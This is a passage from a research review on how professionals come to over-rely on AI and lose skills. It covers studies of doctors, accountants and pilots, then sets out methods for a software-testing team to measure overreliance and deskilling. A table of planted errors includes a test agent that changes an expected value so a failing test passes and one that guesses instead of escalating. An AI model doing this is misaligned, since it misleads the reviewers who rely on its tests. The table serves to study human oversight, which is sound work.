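The best-known evidence on experienced professionals comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed over 2,000 colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and then switched it on on some days and off on others. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer:

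| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before | Not yet introduced | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors had also found more adenomas before AI was introduced than they later found with it, although that difference could be due to chance. Comparing only the last two rows would miss this and make it look as if AI had improved detection. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group were already used to it.

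The main objection is that other things changed at the same time, and the study had no centres without AI for comparison. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or hurried. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution about concluding that AI alone was responsible.

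Budzyń and colleagues reply that, after they adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. But they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so the adjustment doesn't rule out that the doctors were hurrying.

The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though this difference could be due to chance. It fell most at the centres where it had been highest at the start. Some of this may be regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed.

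If AI did cause the fall, reduced effort is a more likely explanation than lost skill. The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience and still performed nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused without the AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they used such a system, and another in which people searching mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

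Experiments on brief AI use also show that effort can drop quickly. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people persisted less, and did worse unaided, immediately after a short period with AI, which is too soon for a well-practised skill to have faded.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the colonoscopy study published under the same title, offer a more favourable interpretation. Doctors who expect the AI to spot growths may pay more attention to examining the whole bowel lining and judging which growths matter. The letter calls this "skill reallocation" and considers it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Nobody has shown that the Polish doctors improved at those other tasks. In their published reply, Budzyń and his co-authors describe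 their work as hypothesis-generating and call for clinical trials to find out whether the effect is real.

### Accountants after years of automation

Accountants at a Finnish company had much longer to forget their skills. For *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) interviewed them after the company withdrew a program that handled the accounting of equipment and other long-term assets. The program, which was not AI, calculated how to spread the cost of these assets over several years, both for the company's accounts and for its tax returns, since Finnish rules allow the two to differ. It also filled in the tax forms.

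When the company replaced the program with a more general system in 2015, the accountants had to do much of the work by hand and often didn't know how. One had lost the skill, and another, who had started after the program arrived, had never learned it. Reduced effort can't easily explain their difficulties, because both were trying to do the work.

The accountants did not notice the problem while the program was running. They trusted it because they rarely had reason to doubt it, and they seldom opened its built-in explanations. When the company planned the new system, the accountants couldn't list the functions they needed because they didn't know everything the old one had done. "We kind of did not even know it," one said. Months after the change, they found that the balance sheet didn't match, because nobody had carried out a step the old program had performed automatically.

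They recovered by studying the regulations, copying the old program's forms into spreadsheets to work out its logic, writing manuals and attending courses. For the hardest cases, the company paid the old program's supplier for advice.

The evidence comes from people's recollections rather than tests of their skill. Only three interviewees had worked with both systems. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, later interviewed some of the original interviewees again, but the evidence still covers only one company. One paper reports that the accountants had used the program for over a decade, while the other reports seven years. Some of the errors may have resulted more from a poorly planned change of system than from lost skill, since even an expert might have assumed that the new system still performed the missing step.

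### Pilots' manual and mental skills

Some skills survive long disuse better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the steering guidance switched off, yet most could still control the aircraft by hand with few serious errors.

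They did worse at keeping track of the flight without the navigation computer. Fifteen of the 16 could tune the older radio equipment, so they had not forgotten how to operate it. But seven misjudged the point at which to abandon a landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made none of the navigation errors the researchers recorded.

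The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. When one altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 compared that altimeter with the others. The other five pilots all strayed from their assigned altitude. A tester might likewise notice an odd result without checking it against the specification.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. All 16 said they had once trained considerably in the older form of navigation, and none still practised it, so it is plausible that their skills had faded. But pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session also made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). They might have lost the skill through years of inattentive monitoring, as the researchers suggest, or they might have paid less attention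 that day.

An older experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), which Casner and colleagues describe, gives clearer evidence that skills fade. The researchers trained pilots until they were proficient, had them stop flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, doing mental calculations and recognising abnormal situations. Unlike these pilots, an engineer with an AI system still sees the work being done and can follow it.

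If software testing is similar, testers would get worse at choosing inputs and diagnosing failures long before they forgot how to operate their tools. No experiment has tested this.

### No long-term test of engineers yet

No published study appears to have tested how well professional engineers or software testers work without AI, both before and after months of using it. In August 2026, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* reviewed much of the evidence on other groups and concluded that none of it can replace a delayed test of how well people check AI output.

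*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) compares how newer and established competitive programmers practise, inferring AI use from their practice style rather than observing it directly. The shift towards a style consistent with AI help came from newer programmers, not from established ones changing their habits. The data are therefore better evidence of how people now learn than of whether experienced programmers lose skill.

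Studies of working engineers have not measured how well they perform without AI. Sergeyuk and colleagues analysed logs covering two years of behaviour, and Vella and Blincoe asked people about their experience twice over six months, but neither study tested anyone without AI. Awan found no decline in testing discipline in projects that adopted agents, but those developers could still use AI to write their tests.

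Some engineers worry about their skills. For *Out of Place in My Own Work*, Russo (2026) interviewed 21 software engineers about feeling disconnected from their code and unsure of their abilities. *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* (Srinivasa Desikan, 2026) describes a developer, Namanyay Goel, who realised during a ChatGPT outage that he had stopped reading documentation and now pasted error messages into a chatbot instead of working out what they meant. His habits had clearly changed, but only a test could show whether he could still have diagnosed the errors after an hour of trying.

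### Which skills people still need

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it any more. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the examples of handwriting after computers and manual gear changes after automatic transmissions. Keeping up an obsolete skill takes time that people could spend learning something more useful. Engineers who work with AI practise giving instructions, comparing solutions and judging output, and may get better at these tasks.

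The return to manual work frustrated the accounting company's manager, who thought automation was the right choice with such thin profit margins. But he also thought his staff had become better at noticing when a figure made no sense.

According to Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, skill loss becomes a problem when people remain accountable for work they no longer understand well enough to step in if the automation fails. An engineer may need a skill when the AI is unavailable or wrong. Outages are rare, and many teams could wait for the system to return. Errors are the stronger reason to keep a skill, but only if people need that skill to notice them.

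In the shop example, a tester who forgets how to write an assertion in Python loses little. If the AI gets the syntax wrong, the test won't run, and anyone can see that. But if the AI copies a wrong price from the faulty code, the test passes, and the tester can catch the error only by working out the right price from the specification. The tester can't get that price from knowing how the AI system works or how to write a good prompt.

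Anthropic similarly gave most weight in its quiz to finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts, and expected remembering syntax to matter less as AI writes more code. A tester who checks AI-written tests also has to choose inputs that could expose a fault and, when a test fails, decide whether the test or the code is wrong. Kaufman's experiment showed that people are often bad at this even without loss of skill.

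A second AI system could do some of this checking, and AI reviewers already catch many bugs that people miss. If they became so reliable that a person added nothing, the skill of checking would be obsolete too, and the team should stop counting the person as a safeguard. As long as the team relies on a person to check, that person needs to be able to recognise errors that the AI systems miss.

Junior engineers may find it hardest to learn to check AI's output. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026) reports interviews with 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil, who mostly decided whether to use AI based on whether they could check the result. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do." This rule is sensible, but it is harder to follow when teams set deadlines that assume people use AI, as some do, and when AI does many of the simple tasks from which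 juniors used to learn.

Bastos and Ribeiro describe a "formative paradox", in which using AI leads newcomers to learn less deeply, so they find it harder to develop the judgement they need to check its work. The interviews record what a few juniors believe about their own learning and don't measure how much they learned. But Anthropic's trial found the largest gap on questions about finding errors, a skill needed for checking AI's work. Experienced engineers' good results today may depend on skills they built before they had AI, as with the former manual operators Bainbridge described.

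## How to measure the effects in a testing team

A team's ordinary records can't show whether its testers rely too much on AI, because they include which suggestions people merged but not what those people would have decided alone or how many suggestions were wrong. Surveys have a similar limit. Most of the software engineers surveyed in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) rejected deploying AI-written code without review, although many also said they asked a language model before turning to documentation or colleagues. Their answers don't show how many errors their reviews catch.

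A team can measure overreliance in a few weeks by giving testers tasks with known answers, along with AI advice that contains known errors. Measuring loss of skill takes months, because the team has to test the same people again without AI.

### Programs with known faults

Researchers need to know in advance what there is to find. They can get faults from three sources, and each leaves something out:

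| Source | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded by hand | A colleague changes "100 or more" to "more than 100" | Faults that the colleague would not think of |
| Mutation | A tool makes thousands of small changes, such as swapping one comparison sign for another | Misunderstandings that affect several parts of a program |
| Historical | Real bugs from a project's past, with the fixes that followed | Faults that nobody ever found |

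Mutation tools also make some changes that don't affect the program's behavior, and someone has to remove these. For historical bugs from public projects, the AI system's training data may include the fixes. Enoiu recommends naturally occurring faults from both open-source and industrial software. A team's own past bugs are probably the best choice, as long as the testers in the study didn't work on them. The team can then seed a few faults of any kind that its history lacks.

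The set should also include plenty of correct code. Otherwise a tester who calls everything faulty would get a perfect score.

Each task needs a specification that determines the correct answer, because accepting wrong advice is overreliance only if the person could have found the error with reasonable effort. A short trial run with testers from outside the study can show whether this is the case. If most of them find the error within a few minutes when asked to check for it, a participant's later acceptance of it counts as overreliance. If none of them can find it, the task is too hard to be much use for measuring reliance.

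### Fixing the AI's advice in advance

Showing every tester the same stored advice is easier than having them chat with a live model. The researchers run the AI system on every task beforehand, check its output against the specification and keep a selection with the desired number and kinds of errors. In live chats, testers all get different advice, and the researchers have to work out afterwards what was wrong with it.

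In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) controlled how often the AI's advice was wrong. They asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with help from an AI system. The system was right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose each person's 16 reviews so that it was right on eight and wrong on eight.

Giving testers a high share of wrong advice provides more data on how they handle it, but they may notice the errors and stop trusting the system. At a realistic error rate of 5%, a tester who makes 20 decisions sees only one wrong suggestion. A rate of 20% to 30% is a reasonable compromise and gives each tester four to six. The results will describe how testers treat a system with that error rate, and they may check a more accurate one less. A team with enough testers could give two groups different error rates to see how much the rate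 changes their behavior.

Errors that the AI system really made are better to use than invented ones, which may be easier to spot. The sample should include expected results copied from faulty code, false alarms and lists of tests that leave out an important case. Testers can't ask follow-up questions about stored advice, which is a serious drawback. A study of chatbots or agents may therefore need a live system, with two people labelling its errors afterwards.

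### Running the comparison

The team needs three scores on the same tasks: the testers alone, the AI alone, and both together. To get the AI's score, the team only has to score its stored advice. For the other two, each tester can do half of the tasks with AI and half without. The team should choose at random which tasks come with AI and which half comes first. Otherwise the effects of practice or easier tasks could be mistaken for an effect of AI, as may have happened in the game-testing experiment and in Cai's study of a testing chatbot.

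A single task with AI might go like this:

1. The tester reads the specification and sees an input with the program's output, such as an order of 100 and a price of 100.
2. The tester says whether the output is right and how confident they are.
3. The AI's verdict appears.
4. The tester gives a final answer and a new confidence rating.

Researchers call this arrangement a judge-advisor system, a name from older research on human advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) followed the same steps and also asked participants which features the AI had highlighted, to check that they had read the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which asked for an answer both before and after the advice. But 20 of the 22 tested laypeople or online workers instead of people who knew the subject, so even a modest study of professional testers would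 add to the research.

The software should also record how long each step takes and whether the tester opens the specification after seeing the advice. These records help distinguish testers who never checked the advice from those who checked it and missed the error.

This procedure measures how people respond to a suggestion, so it can't reveal omission errors. Measuring those requires an open search, in which testers get a program, a list of AI-written tests that misses some of its faults, and a fixed time to find faults. The team then compares how many of the faults the list misses are found by these testers, as a share, with the share found by other testers who search the same program without a list.

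### Two measures of reliance

Schemmer and colleagues use the two answers to define two measures:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Here is an invented set of 100 decisions about whether a program's output is right:

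| First answer | AI's advice | Decisions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Relative AI reliance is 15 ÷ 25, or 60%. Relative self-reliance is 14 ÷ 20, or 70%. The testers were right 65 times at first and 74 times in the end, while the AI was right 70 times.

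Both measures exclude the 55 decisions in which the tester's first answer already matched the advice. Schemmer and colleagues leave out such cases because nobody can tell whether a person who gives the same answer twice relied on the AI or on themselves. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the same objection to studies that treat agreement as reliance. In the example, the final answer matched wrong advice in 16 of 30 cases, so counting agreement as reliance would give an overreliance rate of 53%. But in ten of those 16 cases, the tester had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. The AI's agreement may still have done harm in those ten cases by discouraging the tester from looking again.

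The two measures only make sense together, because a tester who never changes an answer gets 100% for self-reliance. Comparing how often people switch to right advice and to wrong advice shows how well they tell the two apart. In the example, they switch in 60% of disagreements when the AI is right and 30% when it is wrong, so they can distinguish right advice from wrong to some extent.

In the hotel experiment, people who saw only the AI's verdict had a relative AI reliance of 29.6%, meaning they switched to right advice 29.6% of the time. Their relative self-reliance was 71.9%, meaning they switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time. These rates are so close that people could hardly tell right advice from wrong, although the researchers took the 71.9% as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. A second group, who also saw which words had influenced the AI, did slightly better, switching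 to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6%. The task was very hard, and people were right only about 55% of the time on their own.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds a comparison with the best score anyone could get by combining the person's first answers with the AI's. In the invented example, a person who always knew which of the two to believe would score 90. Someone who knew only the two answers would do best by siding with the AI in every disagreement, since it was right in 25 of the 45, and would score 70. The testers scored 74, so they must have used other information, for example from rereading the specification.

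When engineers answer a task again after seeing AI advice, their answers could improve just because they took a second look. To check for this, the team can ask for a second answer on some tasks without showing any advice in between.

For judgements on a scale, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. If a tester rates a module's risk at 4 out of 10, the AI says 8 and the tester settles on 6, the weight is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. The weight measures how far the advice moved the tester, but not whether the move improved the rating.

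Confidence ratings help explain who switches to the AI's answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 disagreements between an AI system and 27 people, and found that people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to adopt the AI's (odds ratio 0.58). If testers keep their right answers only when they feel sure, the team should examine the tasks where they feel unsure.

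### How a first answer changes behaviour

People who give an answer before seeing the AI's advice may defend it, so asking for one can change the behaviour the study is meant to measure. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the AI's output.

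When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its output from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing it. Those who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, and only about 5% of the ones that disagreed with the AI. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, so answering first did not slow the work.

On findings where experts usually agree, radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62% for those who saw the advice from the start) but less often when it was right (94% compared with 96%). These gaps are small for a study with 19 people, and Fogliato and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment of their own in which the order had no effect. Still, a study that always asks for a first answer probably underestimates how much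 testers rely on AI in everyday work, where nobody asks them for one.

The team can solve this by including some tasks on which the advice appears immediately. It can't calculate Schemmer's two measures for these tasks, but it can compare accuracy with advice to unaided accuracy on the same tasks, separately for right and wrong advice. Xu and colleagues used this comparison to distinguish two kinds of help. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers helped them where the AI was right. Letting the AI do parts of the task had no clear effect, whether it was right (−7.7 points) or wrong (+1.2 points). If testers accept much more wrong advice when they aren't asked for a first answer, the team should use the results from those tasks to describe its normal work.

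### Measuring influence

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) proposes several more measures based on the same two answers. Its influence index is a person's agreement with the AI in the final answers minus their agreement in the first answers, with both adjusted for agreement expected by chance. In the invented example, agreement rises from 55% to 76% before that adjustment. An index of zero means that the advice brought people no closer to the AI's answers.

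They applied their measures to four studies in which doctors made over 15,000 decisions. Two of the studies show why agreement alone is misleading:

| | Knee MRI scans | Spine X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 71% | 72% |
| Answers that doctors changed | 6% | 24% |
| Influence index | 0.00 | 0.27 |

The doctors in the MRI and X-ray studies ended up agreeing with the AI about equally often, but those in the MRI study would have done so without its advice. The X-ray figures are less certain because they come from seven doctors who each judged 12 images.

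The framework also turns overreliance into an odds ratio. With D for right first answers that people gave up after wrong advice, K for those they kept, and N for all decisions:

automation bias = [D ÷ (N − D)] ÷ [K ÷ (N − K)]

The invented example gives (6 ÷ 94) ÷ (14 ÷ 86), or about 0.39. A value above 1 would mean that people gave up right answers more often than they kept them. A matching ratio for "self-anchoring" compares the wrong answers that people kept despite right advice with those they corrected. It is 0.63 in the example but 6.94 in the MRI study, where doctors mostly kept their wrong answers.

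Campagner and colleagues prefer these ratios to Schemmer's measures partly because the ratios use all N decisions. However, including the decisions in which the person and the AI agreed adds little information, because those decisions do not show how people handle disagreement. Schemmer's percentages are also easier to explain to a team.

Their measure of "appropriate influence" is harder to use. When a person and the AI are both right from the start, it counts the case as a success only if the person becomes more confident. Someone who was already certain can't become more confident, so the measure penalises confident experts. This may be one reason it came out below zero, meaning worse than chance, in three of the four studies.

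### Twelve kinds of overreliance on test agents

A yes-or-no question about one output covers only a small part of what an agent does. Enoiu's list divides overreliance on test agents into twelve kinds, which can help a team decide what errors to plant. The list comes without a measure for each kind, so the last column suggests one, using the shop example where possible:

| Kind | What the engineer accepts | Planted error, and what to count |
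|---|---|---|
| Goal | The agent's choice of what to test | The agent tests page layout and ignores the new discount. Who adds the discount? |
| Strategy | The agent's testing technique | It tries only typical orders. Who adds boundary values? |
| Claim | What the agent says a test demonstrates | It says a test covers the boundary, but the test uses 150. Who notices? |
| Reason | A plausible reason for having the test | The reason cites a rule that is not in the specification. Who looks it up? |
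| Evidence | Logs, coverage or summaries as sufficient proof | Coverage is 100%, but no test uses 100. Who asks for more? |
| Argument | A coherent case that the tests are adequate | One step of the argument does not follow. Who objects? |
| Execution | A summary of the test run | The summary leaves out a skipped test. Who opens the full results? |
| Oracle | Expected results with weak support | The test expects 100 instead of 90. Who corrects it? |
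| Delegation | That another agent did its part | The second agent did half of the task. Who checks? |
| Regeneration | That rewritten tests are as good as the old ones | The new tests drop an old check. Who restores it? |
| Escalation | That the agent will ask for help when necessary | The specification is ambiguous and the agent guesses. Who spots the guess? |
| Maintenance | That an updated test keeps its purpose | The agent changes 90 to 100 so that the test passes. Who rejects the change? |

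The claim, reason and argument kinds overlap. A team could start with oracle, evidence, execution and maintenance, which are the easiest to score. Enoiu suggests more general measures, including how often people challenge or override an agent, whether they inspect its evidence, and whether they notice that a test no longer serves its goal.

One scenario in the paper would make a good trial task. After a change to an industrial control system, one agent rewrites the boundary tests and asks a second agent to check how inputs interact. The second agent reports no failures, but it has tested only single interactions. A third agent flags an important untested interaction, but this doesn't show in the summary. A tester who reads only the summary will approve the tests.

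The list is conceptual and untested, so nobody knows whether the twelve kinds are distinct or which are common. A tester might also miss a planted error because it is hard to find, rather than because they relied on the agent. To separate the two causes, a team can give half of the testers the same material and tell them that a colleague wrote it. If both groups miss the error equally often, the problem is probably how well the testers review in general.

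### Testing people on good and badly misleading advice

Planted errors vary in how convincing they are, and an average over all of them can hide the worst cases. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a way to avoid this problem, called Joint Activity Testing. It tests people and AI together on a range of difficult cases, including some where the AI does well, some where it does moderately well and some where it fails badly, and reports the results separately.

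In their largest study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each looked at ten real cases from intensive care and rated how concerned they were about the patient. Besides the patient's data, they saw one of the following:

- nothing from the AI
- the AI's estimate of the chance that the patient would need emergency care
- AI notes that highlighted the relevant data
- both the estimate and the notes

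A good rating was high for patients who later had an emergency and low for the others. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the AI's estimate was most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when it was most misleading.

These percentages are relative to how well participants told emergencies apart from other patients without AI. Suppose that, unaided, they rate emergencies three points higher. A loss of 100% would remove that gap, and a loss of 120% would put emergencies 0.6 points below other patients. Misleading estimates therefore led participants to worry more about the wrong patients, including in routine cases that people without AI handled easily.

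Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that participants' performance fell sharply even when the notes did not support the AI's estimate. The researchers' later analyses suggest that participants couldn't reliably recognise a wrong estimate, so the researchers don't think they were lazy or had deliberately left the decision to the AI.

Most participants were undergraduates who gave ratings and did not treat anyone. The largest losses come from the most misleading cases, and the study does not show how often such cases occur in a hospital. To estimate the overall effect, a team would have to weight each result by how often advice of that quality occurs, as in the formula for joint accuracy.

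For software testing, the researchers could sort the stored advice into four levels:

1. The expected result and the explanation are both right.
2. The advice is right but incomplete.
3. The expected result is wrong, and the explanation contains a visible contradiction.
4. The expected result is wrong, and the explanation is convincing.

The team would then use a graph to compare accuracy with and without AI at each level. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) describes such graphs as a way to see both how well a combination of people and machines performs overall and how brittle it is. If accuracy falls slightly at level 3 and sharply at level 4, testers are probably reading the explanations without checking the specification.

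### Measuring loss of skill

A study of deskilling needs earlier scores to compare with, so it has to start before people get the AI system, or at least before they start using it for a new kind of work:

1. Test everyone without AI.
2. Choose at random who gets AI and who keeps working without it.
3. Test both groups without AI after three months and again after six.
4. Give everyone two weeks of practice by hand, then test them a fourth time.

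The control group makes a difference-in-differences estimate possible. Suppose the share of faults found falls from 60% to 54% in the AI group, but rises from 60% to 62% in the control group because the testers have got used to the tests. The estimated effect of AI is then −8 percentage points.

Many testers will refuse to work without AI for six months. A control group could instead work by hand one day a week, but the study would then measure whether regular practice preserves skill. A small difference between the groups could mean either that AI does no harm or that one day a week is not enough practice.

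The four tests need different tasks, so that nobody can answer from memory, and they should be equally difficult. The researchers can write four versions with the same mix of faults, try them on outside testers and replace tasks until the average scores are similar. A quarter of each group then takes the versions in the order A, B, C, D, another quarter in the order B, C, D, A, and so on. If version C is still harder than the rest, it will lower both groups' scores equally.

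Separate scores for choosing inputs, working out expected results and diagnosing failures are more useful than a single total, because some skills may fade faster than others, as they did among aircraft pilots.

The fourth test helps distinguish a faded skill from one that people never learned, since a faded skill should return quickly with practice. To check for lack of effort, the researchers can offer half of each group a bonus for every fault found and give everyone the same time limit.

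Junior testers need a somewhat different study, because they have few skills to lose. Half of them could learn an unfamiliar program or testing technique with AI and half without. Everyone would take a test without AI at the end of the training, as in Anthropic's trial, and another several weeks later.

### How many testers a study needs

Suppose testers without AI experience find 60% of the faults, and the team wants to detect a fall to 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent decisions in each group is:

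n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5] ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² = 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 384

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

If each tester makes 20 decisions, those decisions are not independent, because a good tester tends to do well on all of them. The within-tester correlation measures this similarity. At a correlation of 0.1, each group needs more decisions by a factor of:

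1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

That makes about 1,114 decisions, or 56 testers per group and 112 in total. Giving each tester more decisions reduces the number of testers only a little. With 40 decisions each, the study would still need 48 testers per group.

Few companies can spare that many testers, but adjusting for each tester's score on the first test can reduce the number needed. If scores on the first and later tests have a correlation of 0.6, the adjusted analysis needs only 64% as many testers (1 − 0.6²), or 36 per group. Without the adjustment, a team of 16 testers, eight in each group, could reliably detect only a fall of about 26 points or more. Several teams or companies would therefore have to run a deskilling study together.

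The immediate effect of AI is much easier to measure because each tester can work both with and without it, so differences in ability between testers mostly cancel out. On the same assumptions, a study of 18 testers, each making 20 decisions with AI and 20 without, could detect a ten-point difference. The number of testers needed is probably higher because AI will not affect everyone equally.

Each of Schemmer's measures uses only some of the decisions, so the team has to collect more of them. In the invented example, only 20 of the 100 decisions count towards relative self-reliance, so a tester who makes 20 decisions contributes about four. To estimate a relative self-reliance of 70% to within ten percentage points, the team would need about 27 testers.

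These calculations also treat the faults as a fair sample. If everyone judges the same 20 tasks, one or two unusual tasks can change the result, however many testers take part. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, for example, people's accuracy varied widely between functions. A better design draws each tester's tasks from a pool of a hundred or more.

### What can spoil the results

Volunteers for a study of AI may like AI more than their colleagues do, or worry about it more. METR's second experiment lost many of the tasks for which AI was most useful because developers withheld them. In a testing study, researchers should therefore assign the tasks themselves. They should also compare the groups as originally randomized, even if some people in the control group secretly used AI, because those who broke the rule may differ from those who followed it.

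Some testers will also drop out over the six months. If those who feel out of practice skip the last test, the study will miss the loss of skill it was designed to measure. Testers are more likely to stay if their managers never see individual scores.

Testers learn what kind of faults to expect. Someone who has found two boundary errors will look for a third, and early participants may tell later ones what they found. Using each fault only once per person and mixing kinds of faults will reduce the problem, but testers who know they are in a study will probably still check more carefully than usual. With the testers' general consent, a team could instead plant a few wrong suggestions in their daily work over several months. The team would need a reliable way to remove every one before release.

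AI systems can also change during the study. A new model might make fewer errors, or write more convincing explanations for the ones it still makes. Stored advice avoids this problem in a short study, but a six-month study of skill has to follow people's everyday use of AI. The team can ask its supplier for a fixed version, or record which version each person used and when. It can also run the AI system alone on the same 50 tasks every week to detect changes in its accuracy. If everyone in the AI group switches to a new model after three months, the later results will reflect the use of both models in sequence, and the team won't be able to separate their effects.

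## What reduces overreliance and loss of skill

If testers accept too much wrong advice, their team can change when they see the advice, what is shown with it or how they check it. To counter loss of skill, testers mostly need practice. Researchers have tried most of these remedies on students and online workers doing tasks other than testing, so a testing team that adopts one should measure whether it works.

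### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI recommended the swaps and picked the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time.

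In the ordinary versions, people saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation. In the forcing versions, they had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| | Without AI | Ordinary advice | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
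| AI's wrong ingredient removed | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter on this measure, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the figures, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain. On a stricter measure, which also counted the choice of replacement, acceptance of wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so testers may resist the designs that help them most.

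Later results are mixed. In Fogliato's study, radiologists who recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice did slightly better when the AI was wrong and slightly worse when it was right. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to reviewing an agent's test plan. The 214 participants received AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, with errors planted in three. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

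People who examined the assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who considered changes accepted the most. That difference was statistically significant, but no group differed significantly from the people who had no prompt. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the result when it credits the questions about assumptions with reducing overreliance. Participants found the questions about changes more helpful, even though the people who considered changes accepted the most faulty drafts.

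In software testing, the simplest version is for testers to write down the expected result before seeing the AI's. This takes a few seconds for the shop's discount, but for a complicated calculation it could be most of the work the AI was supposed to save. A team might therefore require it only where a missed error would be expensive. No published experiment appears to have tried it with professional testers.

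A team can also have a person and the AI judge each case separately, then ask a second person to settle disagreements. This arrangement beat ordinary advice in the ten datasets of Berger and colleagues. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, it did so by 8.0 percentage points when the first person was among the weakest third and by 1.9 points when they were among the strongest. But a weak second person could make it worse than ordinary advice. A testing team would therefore do better to have junior testers judge first and a senior tester settle the disagreements. The junior testers would also keep practising without AI, although nobody has measured whether this protects their skill.

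### Explanations that make checking easier

Explanations can help people catch wrong advice, or make that advice more convincing. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the effect depends on how much easier it is to check the explanation than to do the task. In their maze experiments, showing the AI's path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but made no difference in the small and medium-sized ones, where finding the exit unaided took less effort.

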